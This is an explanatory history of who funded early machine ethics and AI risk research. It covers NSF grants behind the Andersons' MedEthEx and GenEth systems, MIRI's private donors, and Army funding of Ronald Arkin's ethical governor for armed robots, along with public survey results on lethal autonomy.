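# Who Funded Early Machine Ethics and Early AI Risk Research, and What Difference It Made

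## What were machine ethics and early AI risk research, and how does research get paid for?

Machine ethics is research on giving machines the ability to make or respect moral judgements in their own decisions. AI risk research, which began around 2000, is the study of how very capable AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Its technical part, now called AI alignment, is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend. The two fields started within a few years of each other but had different funders. From about 2005, government science agencies and the US armed forces paid for much of machine ethics. AI risk research depended on gifts from technology entrepreneurs and later on grants from foundations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

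### The two fields

Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 *AI Magazine* article, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. He argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. A community of researchers formed around the term in November 2005, at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, run by AAAI, the main American scholarly society for AI. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen chaired the symposium, one of eight held at the same hotel that weekend. The day before, AAAI held a seminar on AI funding that was open to everyone who had registered.

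The participants were computer scientists and philosophers, and most hoped eventually to build what the philosopher James Moor called an explicit ethical agent. Such an agent holds ethical principles in a form it can compute with and uses them to work out what to do. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designer constrained it to, much as a lift door reopens when someone stands in the way. The Andersons thought explicit agents were worth attempting, though harder to build, because such a machine could justify its choices to the people affected and would have principles to guide it in situations nobody had foreseen.

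The simplest worked example is a program for act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best total consequences. For each action open to the machine, the program takes each person affected and multiplies the intensity of that person's pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 down to −2) by its duration in days and by the probability that it will occur. It then adds up the products:

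total net pleasure of an action = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), over everyone affected

The machine chooses the action with the highest total. The Andersons regarded this as only a starting point, since the sum can favour sacrificing one person to benefit others. They preferred to have the machine weigh several duties against one another. At the same symposium, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello used deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, and Marcello Guarini trained neural networks on moral cases.

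AI risk research began outside the universities, with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Documents from the time suggest a less abrupt turn. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (Timelines) quotes the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already set out the design features that a benevolent AI would require. The founders therefore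 cared about benevolence from early on, but their trust that intelligence would produce it seems to have weakened.

The field's first academic center was the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Timelines, work on AI risk was closely tied until about 2012 to transhumanism, a movement to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits. Few of the people involved held posts in computer science departments.

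The fields had some early contact, which went badly. Bill Hibbard, who had published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, submitted a paper on the ethics and politics of such machines to the 2005 symposium, but the organisers rejected it and offered a poster instead. In a *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Hibbard also found no serious discussion of what intelligent machines would do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work. The rejection may have biased Hibbard's view of the reviewing, and the remark about logic looks slightly overstated, since Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki gave a paper on what statistics could do for ethics. But machine ethicists did study a different subject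 from AI risk researchers. They mostly asked how a machine of modest powers should decide in a particular setting, such as a hospital, while AI risk researchers asked what would happen once a machine became more capable than its designers.

### Public money

A public agency starts by publishing a funding call, which describes the research it wants proposals for. Researchers send proposals, and an agency employee called a program officer chooses among them, usually after merit review, in which outside experts judge each proposal. The grant pays for the proposed project, and the researchers must report on it to the agency. The program officer, who also writes the calls and oversees the grants, is the key figure throughout.

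The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the civilian agency that supports basic research across science and engineering. According to *Phase II*, NSF's guide to proposal review as it stood in 2009, the program officer first checks that the proposal is complete, then finds at least three outside reviewers, who judge it by mail, on a panel or both. They assess its intellectual merit, meaning what the project would add to knowledge, and its broader impacts, meaning what good it would do society. Their reviews are advisory, and the program officer may also consider whether a project is risky but potentially transformative, or whether it would build capacity in a new and promising area. The program officer then recommends funding or declining the proposal to the division director, who normally makes the final decision on scientific grounds.

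NSF made an exception to outside review for its Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGERs), which it reviewed only internally. The award in which the Andersons promised to organise the 2005 symposium was an SGER, as its title shows in Trea's *SGER*, a copy of the award record. NSF therefore funded the field's founding event without needing a panel of outside experts to agree that machine ethics was a subject.

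NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* still lists the two criteria, but the agency now requires less outside review. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that in December 2025 NSF cut the minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, one of whom may be NSF staff. The NSF memo behind the change cited the difficulty of finding three willing reviewers. A White House proposal of May 2026 would go further and give political appointees the power to approve grants. Van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, reports that NSF planned to follow the proposal but dropped the plan for now in November.

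In US defence budgets, "basic research" means research funded without a specific application in mind. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that in 2022 basic and applied research together made up less than a tenth of the Defense Department's research and development spending, and that basic research received about a third as much as applied. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman searched 7,187 military funding documents from 2007 to 2023, read a selection closely, and argue that the label "basic" is misleading. For example, a 2024 call for faculty fellowships offers money for "blue sky" work but requires that it relate to long-term national security needs. They argue that researchers learn to frame their problems as the department would, and can avoid thinking about weapons because their work is called "basic".

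The National Research Council was more comfortable with the arrangement in its earlier *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005). It conceded that, taken literally, the definition of basic research would make a project's classification depend on what the researcher had in mind, but it found that research managers applied the definition consistently and sensibly. It also found no significant diversion of basic research funds into later-stage development. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the Council was checking whether the department spent basic research money on basic research, while Widder and colleagues were asking who decides what that research is about. A project can have no product in view and still be on a topic the Navy chose.

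Each service has an office for this work. The Army Research Office funds scientists outside the Army's own laboratories, and its priorities follow the Army's long-range planning, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office*. The Office of Naval Research, which Congress created in 1946, pays for basic and applied science that may matter to future naval power. Both choose projects by competition. A 2002 White House assessment describes a process in which broad announcements list research areas, researchers propose specific problems, and the proposals then go through merit review. In practice, much depends on the program officer. The Army Research Office tells university scientists that its program managers are experts with "funding authority" who can back riskier proposals, and a set of Department of Defense slides advises academics on how to contact them. The services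 also run the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, or MURI, which makes large multi-year grants to teams from several universities on topics the department announces each year.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is not tied to any one military service. Its task since 1958 has been to produce large technical advances for national security before anyone else does. It hires programme managers for a few years at a time, and each builds a programme around a technical goal, typically with several teams under contract that must meet milestones to stay in. A military service's research office can support a professor's line of thought for a decade, whereas DARPA funds work towards a target set by its own staff.

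These differences could matter a good deal for a field as small as machine ethics was in 2005. Few people were qualified to review a proposal on the subject, and a panel drawn from established fields might well have found such a proposal odd. One interested program officer with a budget was enough to get the field started.

### Private money

Private donors can fund research without issuing a call for proposals. A donor may simply read an essay or meet a researcher and send money. Larger foundations employ staff who investigate applicants and sometimes publish their reasons, but the foundation makes the decision itself and doesn't have to give unsuccessful applicants reviews or an explanation. Much of this money is general support, which funds an organisation as a whole rather than one project.

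General support leaves the recipient free to change direction, and MIRI has done so repeatedly. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent should work. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, which it later judged a failure for the most part, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priority. A university team with an NSF grant would have needed the agency's approval to change the scope of its project. But donors can stop giving at any time, so an organisation that depends on donations has to keep persuading them to give.

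Effective altruists choose where to give by comparing whole causes as well as charities, asking where another dollar or year of work would do the most good. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction ranks near the top because so many future lives depend on it. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI safety a focus area in 2016. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

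### What the records can show

Several kinds of record document this funding, but none is complete. Award databases give the sum, dates, investigators and an abstract for each public grant. Researchers write the abstract before they do the work, so it shows only what they planned. For example, Trea's copy of the Andersons' award mentions a symposium "tentatively planned for fall 2005", and we know from AAAI that it took place. In final reports, where these survive, researchers describe what they believe they achieved, but they are writing to their funders. Acknowledgements in papers link a grant to a result, but researchers usually write that the grant supported the work "in part", which could mean it paid for a salary or a plane ticket. Funding calls are even weaker evidence of what happened because, as Widder and colleagues note, they describe what an agency hopes to fund. The calls in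 their collection also start in late 2007, after the first machine ethics grants.

Donor lists and tax filings are the main evidence on private funding. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* counts 4,488 distinct donors since 2000 and lists the ten who have each given at least $500,000. Two are anonymous cryptocurrency investors. Jaan Tallinn is listed under his own name, but he also funded the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another of the ten, so the ten are not all independent sources of money. Among smaller donors, MIRI names only those who gave at least $5,000 and wanted to be acknowledged.

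Tax filings fill some of the gaps. American nonprofits must make public an annual return, Form 990, that gives their income, spending and purpose, and MIRI posts its own for every year from 2000 to 2022. A charity may leave its donors' names out of the public copy, but a private foundation must list the grants it makes, so a foundation's return can show a gift that the recipient's does not. Searching for such gifts in the early years is slow because complete machine-readable data exist only for returns filed electronically, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings.

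Funding refusals are rarely made public. NSF sends unsuccessful applicants their own reviews but does not tell them which other proposals it declined. Outsiders therefore cannot count the machine ethics proposals that failed, or tell whether the agency was interested in the subject or just received one good application. Private funders' refusals leave even less of a public record. One rare exception, recorded in Timelines, came in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publicly explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute.

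The accounts also leave out unpaid work. The Singularity Institute had a volunteer coordinator by September 2002 and a mailing list for volunteers a month later. In machine ethics, university salaries were the hidden subsidy, because a philosophy professor needs no laboratory and can write about moral machines for years without applying for a grant. Dollar totals therefore understate the effort in both fields, and there is no good way to tell which field's effort they understate more.

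## What did civilian science agencies fund in machine ethics?

Civilian funding is easiest to trace through three NSF awards to the University of Hartford, where Michael Anderson was a computer scientist. His wife, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, worked with him throughout. The first award, "Towards Machine Ethics", was for $110,631 and ran from January 2005 to December 2006. Chris Armen, another computer scientist, joined them on it.

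### How an untested idea won a grant

The first award was a Small Grant for Exploratory Research (SGER), so it needed no outside review. The National Science Foundation offered SGERs for "preliminary work on untested and novel ideas" and told applicants to contact a program officer before applying.

*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) traces the scheme to a worry in the 1980s that peer reviewers turn down unorthodox research. NSF's engineering directorate began a trial of fast, unreviewed grants in 1987. An assessment of the trial concluded that reviewers would not have favoured the projects, often because the underlying ideas were still undeveloped and untested. NSF opened the scheme to all its program officers from the 1990 budget year. Nobody had proved that peer review was biased in this way, and the NSF staff Wagner and Alexander interviewed disagreed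 about it. But nearly all of them thought that SGERs let them support ideas that might have failed in ordinary review.

In practice, a researcher discussed the idea with a program officer, then wrote a proposal of a few pages, and the officer decided whether to fund it. In the 2005 budget year, when the Andersons' grant began, NSF funded 76% of SGER proposals, more than three times the rate for reviewed proposals. That rate overstates how easy the money was to get, since a discouraging conversation would have stopped many weak ideas before anyone wrote them up. Officers also used the scheme sparingly, so an applicant with an odd idea still needed to find one willing to use it. They could have spent up to 5% of NSF's operating budget on SGER grants, but a 2001 review found that they had spent about 0.6%.

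Ephraim Glinert was the program officer on all three of the Andersons' awards. His division, Information and Intelligent Systems, was among the heaviest users of SGERs. The Andersons' SGER was about twice the average size.

In the proposal's abstract, which Trea reproduces, the Andersons and Armen wrote that their subject had seen "little serious scientific effort". So little earlier work might have worried an ordinary review panel, but it came close to qualifying the proposal for an SGER. They promised the 2005 symposium, a website, a position paper and two prototype programs. One prototype would show a system making good use of an ethical dimension, and the other would learn how much weight to give competing duties.

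### From duties to a rule

The team first programmed act utilitarianism, in a system named Jeremy after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. They preferred an approach that weighs several duties, and *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) uses W. D. Ross's theory for this. In 1930, Ross proposed a list of duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, each of which a stronger duty can override. He gave no method other than intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. The team wanted a program to learn how to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

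They chose medical ethics, where they thought ethicists agreed more than elsewhere, and a single kind of dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, and the health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision involves three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. The team called their system MedEthEx.

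In MedEthEx, each of the two actions gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. In the first training case, a patient's long-standing religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for nonmaleficence and +2 for beneficence, since it might save his life, but −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. The +2 for autonomy means the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, with the patient understanding the situation and free of outside pressure and of distortions such as pain or irrational fear. The ethicists' answer is that the health worker should accept the refusal.

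The program then subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. The differences here are −4, −4 and +3, so two duties count against the right answer and one counts for it. The program learned from four cases of this kind:

| Treatment refused, and why | Agreed answer | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probably life-saving antibiotic, because of religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
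| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy offering a few more months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because of depression about the growth | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Reversing the two actions in each case gave the program four examples of a wrong answer as well. The learning method was inductive logic programming, which produces logical rules from examples marked true or false. It starts from the claim that any action is preferable to any other, then adds and tightens conditions until the rule fits all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. If n, b and a are the differences between two actions in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the program's rule prefers the first action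 when at least one of these conditions holds:

- a ≥ 3
- n ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- n ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

The antibiotic case meets the first condition because a is 3. Reversing the actions gives differences of 4, 4 and −3, which meet none of the conditions, so the system advises accepting the refusal. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some avoidable harm or a large loss of benefit.

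The team had planned to learn a weight for each duty, but Anderson and colleagues report that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. Two of their training cases require incompatible weights. If x, y and z are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, getting the antibiotic case right requires 3z > 4x + 4y. Getting the chemotherapy case right requires 2x + 2y > 2z, and so 4x + 4y > 4z. Together these require 3z > 4z, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight. The importance of autonomy depends on whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous, which a logical rule can capture but a fixed weight can't.

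This result is neat but small, because the dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The harm at stake can be nil, moderate or severe, the benefit can vary in the same way, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not. The rule gave the agreed answer in the 14 cases that the program had not seen. It tells the program to accept all nine fully autonomous refusals and challenge seven of the other nine. A person could have written it by hand, although the Andersons said that, as far as they knew, nobody had. The agreed answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the test shows that the rule fits their judgements but not whether those judgements are right.

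Much of the moral difficulty also lies in the scores, which a person has to supply. If the patient had refused the antibiotic because of a false rumour, accepting the refusal would score +1 for autonomy instead of +2. The differences in favour of trying again would then be 4, 4 and −2, which meet the third condition, so the advice would change. Whoever decides that a religious conviction is an autonomous reason and a rumour is not therefore determines the program's advice.

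Bruce McLaren had earlier built programs that left such decisions to people. One of them, Truth-Teller, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the morally relevant similarities and differences. Another, SIROCCO, searches for past cases and principles relevant to a new dilemma in engineering ethics. It did retrieve relevant cases, but it did less well than an ethics review board at the same task. McLaren thought problems in ethics were too ill-defined for a program to deduce answers. The Andersons thought this might not be true in a narrow enough domain, and MedEthEx is some evidence for their view, at least for very narrow domains.

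### From advice to robots

The Andersons started with an adviser partly because they expected the public to accept it more easily than a machine that acts by itself. Their next system, EthEl, does act by itself, reminding an elderly patient to take medicine and deciding when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that the patient has refused. They reused the MedEthEx rule, treating "notify the overseer" as equivalent to "try again".

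EthEl added time to the calculation. The overseer enters when the medicine is due, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, how many hours that harm would take to occur, and the same information about lost benefit. As the hours pass, EthEl raises the scores for reminding the patient and lowers those for leaving the patient alone. It reminds the patient once the rule favours doing so. If the patient ignores the reminders, it contacts the overseer once the rule favours that. A patient might therefore hear little after skipping a vitamin but would soon get a call from the doctor after skipping a heart drug.

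By 2010 the rule was running in Nao, a robot about the size of a toddler. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* said the Andersons were the first to program a robot to behave ethically. The university magazine had reason to favour its own professor, and whether the claim is true depends on what counts as ethical behaviour. But the robot did act on a moral principle that a program had derived from cases, which is what the Andersons had set out to show.

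The work on Nao fell between the first award, which ended in December 2006, and the second, which began in September 2011. The Andersons presumably relied on their university salaries, perhaps with a little support from elsewhere.

The second award, IIS-1151305, was an EAGER, the type of grant that replaced the SGER for exploratory work. It was for $76,243 and ran until May 2015. According to the National Science Foundation's *EAGER* (2011), the aim was a general method for discovering ethical principles, which other experts would then evaluate. In MedEthEx, the team had fixed the duties and the scales in advance. The new system was meant to build its description of a dilemma piece by piece, along with a principle for resolving it, so that the same software could work in many settings.

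The result was GenEth, short for "general ethical dilemma analyzer". An ethicist describes a case to the program and gives the right answer, and the program revises its principle to fit, again using inductive logic programming. *GenEth*, a web page from Franz, the company whose programming language the Andersons used, credits both NSF awards and the couple's two universities with supporting the software.

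Anderson and Anderson (2014) used their system, GenEth, to find ethical principles in several domains and checked these with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a human's. The Andersons compared their system's choices in a set of dilemmas with those of ethicists, because they considered ordinary human behaviour too low a standard. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce expert opinion on the kinds of case it was built for, but weaker evidence about dilemmas on which experts disagree, because the method needs a consensus to learn from.

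The third award, IIS-1449155, whose number suggests a 2014 proposal, was for applying the method to robots again. The abstract in Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a plan to list all the ethically significant actions open to an eldercare robot and find a principle that ranks them. The robot would then do whatever ranked highest at each moment. Michael Anderson planned to try this first in a simulated assisted-living facility and then on a real robot in a laboratory. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) describe the method working in both a simulated and a real robot. They expect ethicists to agree often enough because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another.

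Grantome's copy of the record omits the amount of the third award. The first two total $186,874 over more than ten years. For that sum, NSF got a founding symposium, three working systems and a series of publications, which seems a good return even if one doubts how far the method could go.

### How the researchers justified the work

In all three abstracts, the Andersons' case for the broader impacts of their work was that the public would trust machines that behaved well and let them do more. In 2005 the team wrote that the behaviour of autonomous machines with an ethical dimension "might be more socially acceptable in real-world environments". The 2011 abstract said the work would "bolster society's support for their development". In the third, Michael Anderson suggested that people might permit ethical machines to work with more autonomy and in more areas of life.

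Safety was also part of the argument. The first abstract included a warning that relying on machine intelligence to change the world "without some restraint can be dangerous", which an AI risk researcher of the time could have written. But the danger it described came from machines with limited tasks and little supervision, and the proposed remedy was to give them principles.

The other recurring promise was insight into ethics itself. In the 2011 abstract, this is a by-product, though one from which "breakthroughs in ethical theory are likely to result". Treating ethical insight as secondary makes sense in a proposal to a computing division, but "breakthroughs" looks too strong. The clearest philosophical result was the MedEthEx rule, which supports Ross's existing view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. The work probably did more for ethics by showing how much a philosopher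 must specify before a theory gives definite answers.

### Other civilian grants

NSF gave more money to a machine ethics project at Tufts University than to the Andersons. The six-year award, which began in September 2013, was for $949,924, about five times the Andersons' first two awards combined. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots* (Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, 2014) appears to describe the same project. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a patient's face, so that caregivers misread the lack of expression as a lack of interest. The researchers proposed a robot that would be present with the patient and caregiver and use artificial versions of moral emotions to convey what the patient's face could not.

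According to the abstract in Grantome (2013), the robot was intended, among other things, to reason abstractly about morality, and the team could build on existing robot control systems with "ethical control mechanisms". Ronald Arkin had developed such mechanisms for military robots with Army money, so this civilian research benefited from earlier military spending. A second NSF award, IIS-1317214, has the same abstract in Grantome, so the whole project probably cost more than the Tufts figure.

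The National Science Foundation also had a larger budget for ethics education. *Ethics Education in Science and Engineering (EESE)*, a funding call with deadlines from 2011 to 2013, offered about $3 million for an expected six to ten projects on teaching ethics to graduate students in science and engineering. Ethical issues in robotics were among its priorities, and Glinert was one of the officers whom applicants could contact, but a proposal to teach ethics to robots would not have qualified.

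By the end of 2016, the National Science Foundation (NSF) had issued a call, *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, for research on physical systems that are "cognizant, taskable, reflective, ethical, and knowledge-rich". Ethics was only one of five properties in the call, which NSF has since archived, but researchers could now propose an ethical robot in response to it, whereas the Andersons had needed an exception to normal review eleven years earlier.

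Public agencies in Europe also paid for related work. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded Verifiable Autonomy, in which the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis and the roboticist Alan Winfield used mathematical methods to check how autonomous systems make decisions, including ethical ones. The European Commission funded ETHICBOTS, which began in 2005 and was mostly about the ethical problems that robots raise for people, so it belongs more to the ethics of robotics than to machine ethics.

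More recent NSF money has gone to early-career faculty through CAREER awards. *Engineering professor receives NSF CAREER Award to advance robot ethics research* (Pick, 2021) reports one to Alan Wagner of Penn State. Oregon State University's *A world of ethical autonomous systems* describes another, of almost $500,000 over five years, to Houssam Abbas for "computational ethics". Abbas wants autonomous systems to follow the ethical principles of the community they work in, and recognises that these differ from place to place. This is a change from the Andersons' approach, which relied on a consensus of ethicists. Abbas's award went to a single assistant professor and is more than twice the size of the Andersons' first two combined.

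If Wagner's award ran for the usual five years, NSF was still paying for robot ethics in 2026. It is less clear whether the agency made new awards of this kind in 2025 or 2026. Fairfield University's *Fairfield Leads NSF-Funded AI Ethics Collaborative Research Project* describes a project announced in September 2025 that teaches computer science students AI ethics through case studies and games.

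## Why did the US armed forces first pay for robot ethics?

Ronald Arkin, who ran a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech, began working on ethical control for military robots in 2006, when the Army Research Office gave him $290,000 over three years, according to HistoryNet. The project, "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous Systems Deployment", started 18 months after the Andersons' first NSF award and received about $97,000 a year, compared with their $55,000. Arkin wanted to find out which uses of armed robots would be acceptable to soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. He also planned to build an "artificial conscience", software that would keep an armed robot within the laws of war.

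### The reasons given at the time

Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006), a press announcement, gives three reasons for the work. Robots might act more humanely than people do under great stress, as at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers had abused detainees. The software could also warn commanders in the field about the ethical consequences of their decisions, and engineers could build accountability into the robots from the start.

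These were Arkin's reasons, and the Army may have had others. The announcement also promised "a fundamental contribution toward the deployment of intelligent robotic weaponry", and the armed forces expected to have many such weapons. According to HistoryNet, the Pentagon expected a third of its deep-strike aircraft and ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and the Army was planning Future Combat Systems, a $127 billion network of vehicles and weapons. An army with such plans has an obvious reason to find out whether a robot could obey the law.

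But ethics was a minor concern in military robotics as a whole. Eight years after the Army's grant, Arkin's slides for a defence industry audience, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), listed the military's motives for developing robots: needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, letting each soldier strike further and losing fewer soldiers. He added that reducing ethical violations was not yet among them.

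The Army most likely made a small, speculative grant to a researcher it already knew, probably without expecting a product. Arkin had worked on robots for twenty years, with a heavy focus on military uses, and DARPA had paid for several of his projects. The cover of his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), carries a budget code that appears to be the Army's code for basic research.

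### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin based his main argument on how soldiers behave. His best evidence came from a survey of troops in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's Office reported in November 2006. This was four months after Georgia Tech announced the grant, so the survey cannot explain the funding. About 10% of troops said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Fewer than half of the soldiers (47%) and even fewer of the marines (38%) thought that troops should show noncombatants dignity and respect, and well over a third would have allowed torture. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), an account of Arkin's work, noted that stressed, angry or grieving troops were more likely to report mistreating civilians.

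Arkin thought robots could do better. Engineers can build them without anger, and a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target's identity is uncertain. A robot might also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency to fit new information to existing expectations. In his slides, Arkin mentions that this may have been a factor when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

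The survey is good evidence that soldiers often behave badly, but it supports only half of this argument, because Arkin was comparing soldiers with robots that nobody had built. The point about self-protection also applies to a robot that a soldier controls from a safe distance, so it is a better reason for using robots than for letting them decide when to fire. *Seeking the ethical robot* (McNally, 2014) reports Arkin's best example of a decision that a machine has to make alone, which comes from a talk to Army researchers. A weapon in its last few seconds of flight might detect a school bus at the target, when there is no time to ask anyone what to do. This is a strong case for letting a machine call off an attack, but letting a machine start one is much harder to justify.

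Arkin kept his claims narrow. He never expected a perfectly ethical robot. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers on a few specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. "I don't know how to program a robot to be good," he told the Army researchers, but he did know how to put constraints into one.

### The ethical governor

The constraints went into software called the ethical governor, named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running safely. The governor sits between a robot's controller, which selects the next action, and its actuators (the motors and other parts that carry it out). When the controller selects an action that uses lethal force, the governor checks it against the constraints and blocks it if it violates any of them.

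Some constraints are prohibitions, which describe situations in which the robot must not use force, such as when the target is close to a cultural landmark. These come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force in a particular operation. Other constraints are obligations, which describe situations in which the robot's orders require it to use force. The governor allows a proposal only if

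no active prohibition applies, and at least one active obligation applies.

The second condition makes the robot more restrained than the law requires. A soldier may lawfully attack many targets without orders to do so, but Arkin thought legal permission was not enough for a robot, so a robot with no relevant orders holds its fire. Even when a proposal passes both checks, the software tries to reduce harm to bystanders before the robot acts. When a proposal fails, the operator sees which constraint blocked it and can change the plan.

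One of Arkin's example scenarios comes from a recording of an Apache helicopter attack. The pilot reports that a man on the ground is wounded, and the commander tells the pilot to hit him. The laws of war protect wounded fighters who can no longer fight, so a governor with the right prohibition should block the attack. But it can do so only if the robot can detect that the man is wounded. Arkin's slides list detecting that someone is wounded as an open research question, along with automatically telling combatants from noncombatants.

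The Andersons' medical program had a similar weakness, since a person had to score each duty before the program could apply its rule. Arkin's problem was worse because his robot would have to establish the facts with its own sensors during a fight, when people might be trying to deceive it. He assumed that engineers would eventually solve this. The governor is a sensible design if they do, but establishing the facts is most of what makes the laws of war hard to follow.

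A second component, the responsibility advisor, tells operators before a mission what they will be responsible for if they send the robot out. A third, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behaviour after it does something wrong, to make a repeat less likely. Georgia Tech's *Giving Robots a Humane Touch* (2009) describes the adaptor as modelled on human guilt. Arkin designed a fourth component to build ethical limits into each of the robot's behaviours from the start, but the final report lists prototypes only of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor.

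Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Opinio Juris's *"Guilty Robots" in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009) quotes a magazine item that accurately described the result as prototype software. The tests showed that the program could apply its constraints when it had the right information, but that is far from evidence that armed robots would behave better than soldiers.

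According to his final report, Arkin spent a tenth of his time on the project and had a small staff of three half-time graduate students and a part-time undergraduate. They produced a journal article, six conference papers, five technical reports and a position paper for a DARPA workshop, and Arkin wrote a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He also gave 26 talks, many of them to military audiences such as the Army Science Board. One of the graduate students, Alan Wagner, later won the NSF award for robot ethics at Penn State, so the Army helped pay to train a researcher whom the civilian agency went on to fund.

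### What people thought of armed robots

For the other half of the project, Lilia Moshkina and Arkin ran an online survey that closed in October 2007. They asked respondents about a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. They told respondents to assume that the robots would follow the same laws of war as soldiers. They analysed 430 sufficiently complete responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007).

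| Share who found each acceptable | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Average over four situations that involve taking life | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| The same four situations, general public only | 64% | 49% | 25% |

In situations that involved taking life, from open warfare to covert operations, 56% of respondents found it unacceptable to use an autonomous robot. When asked about roles, in a question that did not mention killing, 85% would accept an autonomous robot for reconnaissance but only 30% for crowd control.

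Acceptance of both soldiers and robots was 17 or 18 percentage points lower when the question mentioned killing. The gap between soldiers and autonomous robots stayed at about 35 points. People therefore seem to have objected to the robots' autonomy as well as to the killing.

This result was awkward for the project because most respondents did not want an autonomous robot to kill, even though they had been told to assume that the robots would follow the laws of war. A working governor would have made that assumption true, but it might not have changed many minds.

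Other answers were more favourable to Arkin's approach. Two-thirds (66%) wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, while only 2% wanted lower ones. Most (59%) said a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, though only 49% of those with policymaking experience agreed. Accountability, one of the reasons for the grant, also proved difficult. If a robot under a soldier's control made a lethal mistake, 89% would hold the soldier significantly responsible. If the robot were autonomous, 77% would blame senior officers, 71% the designer and 41% the robot itself.

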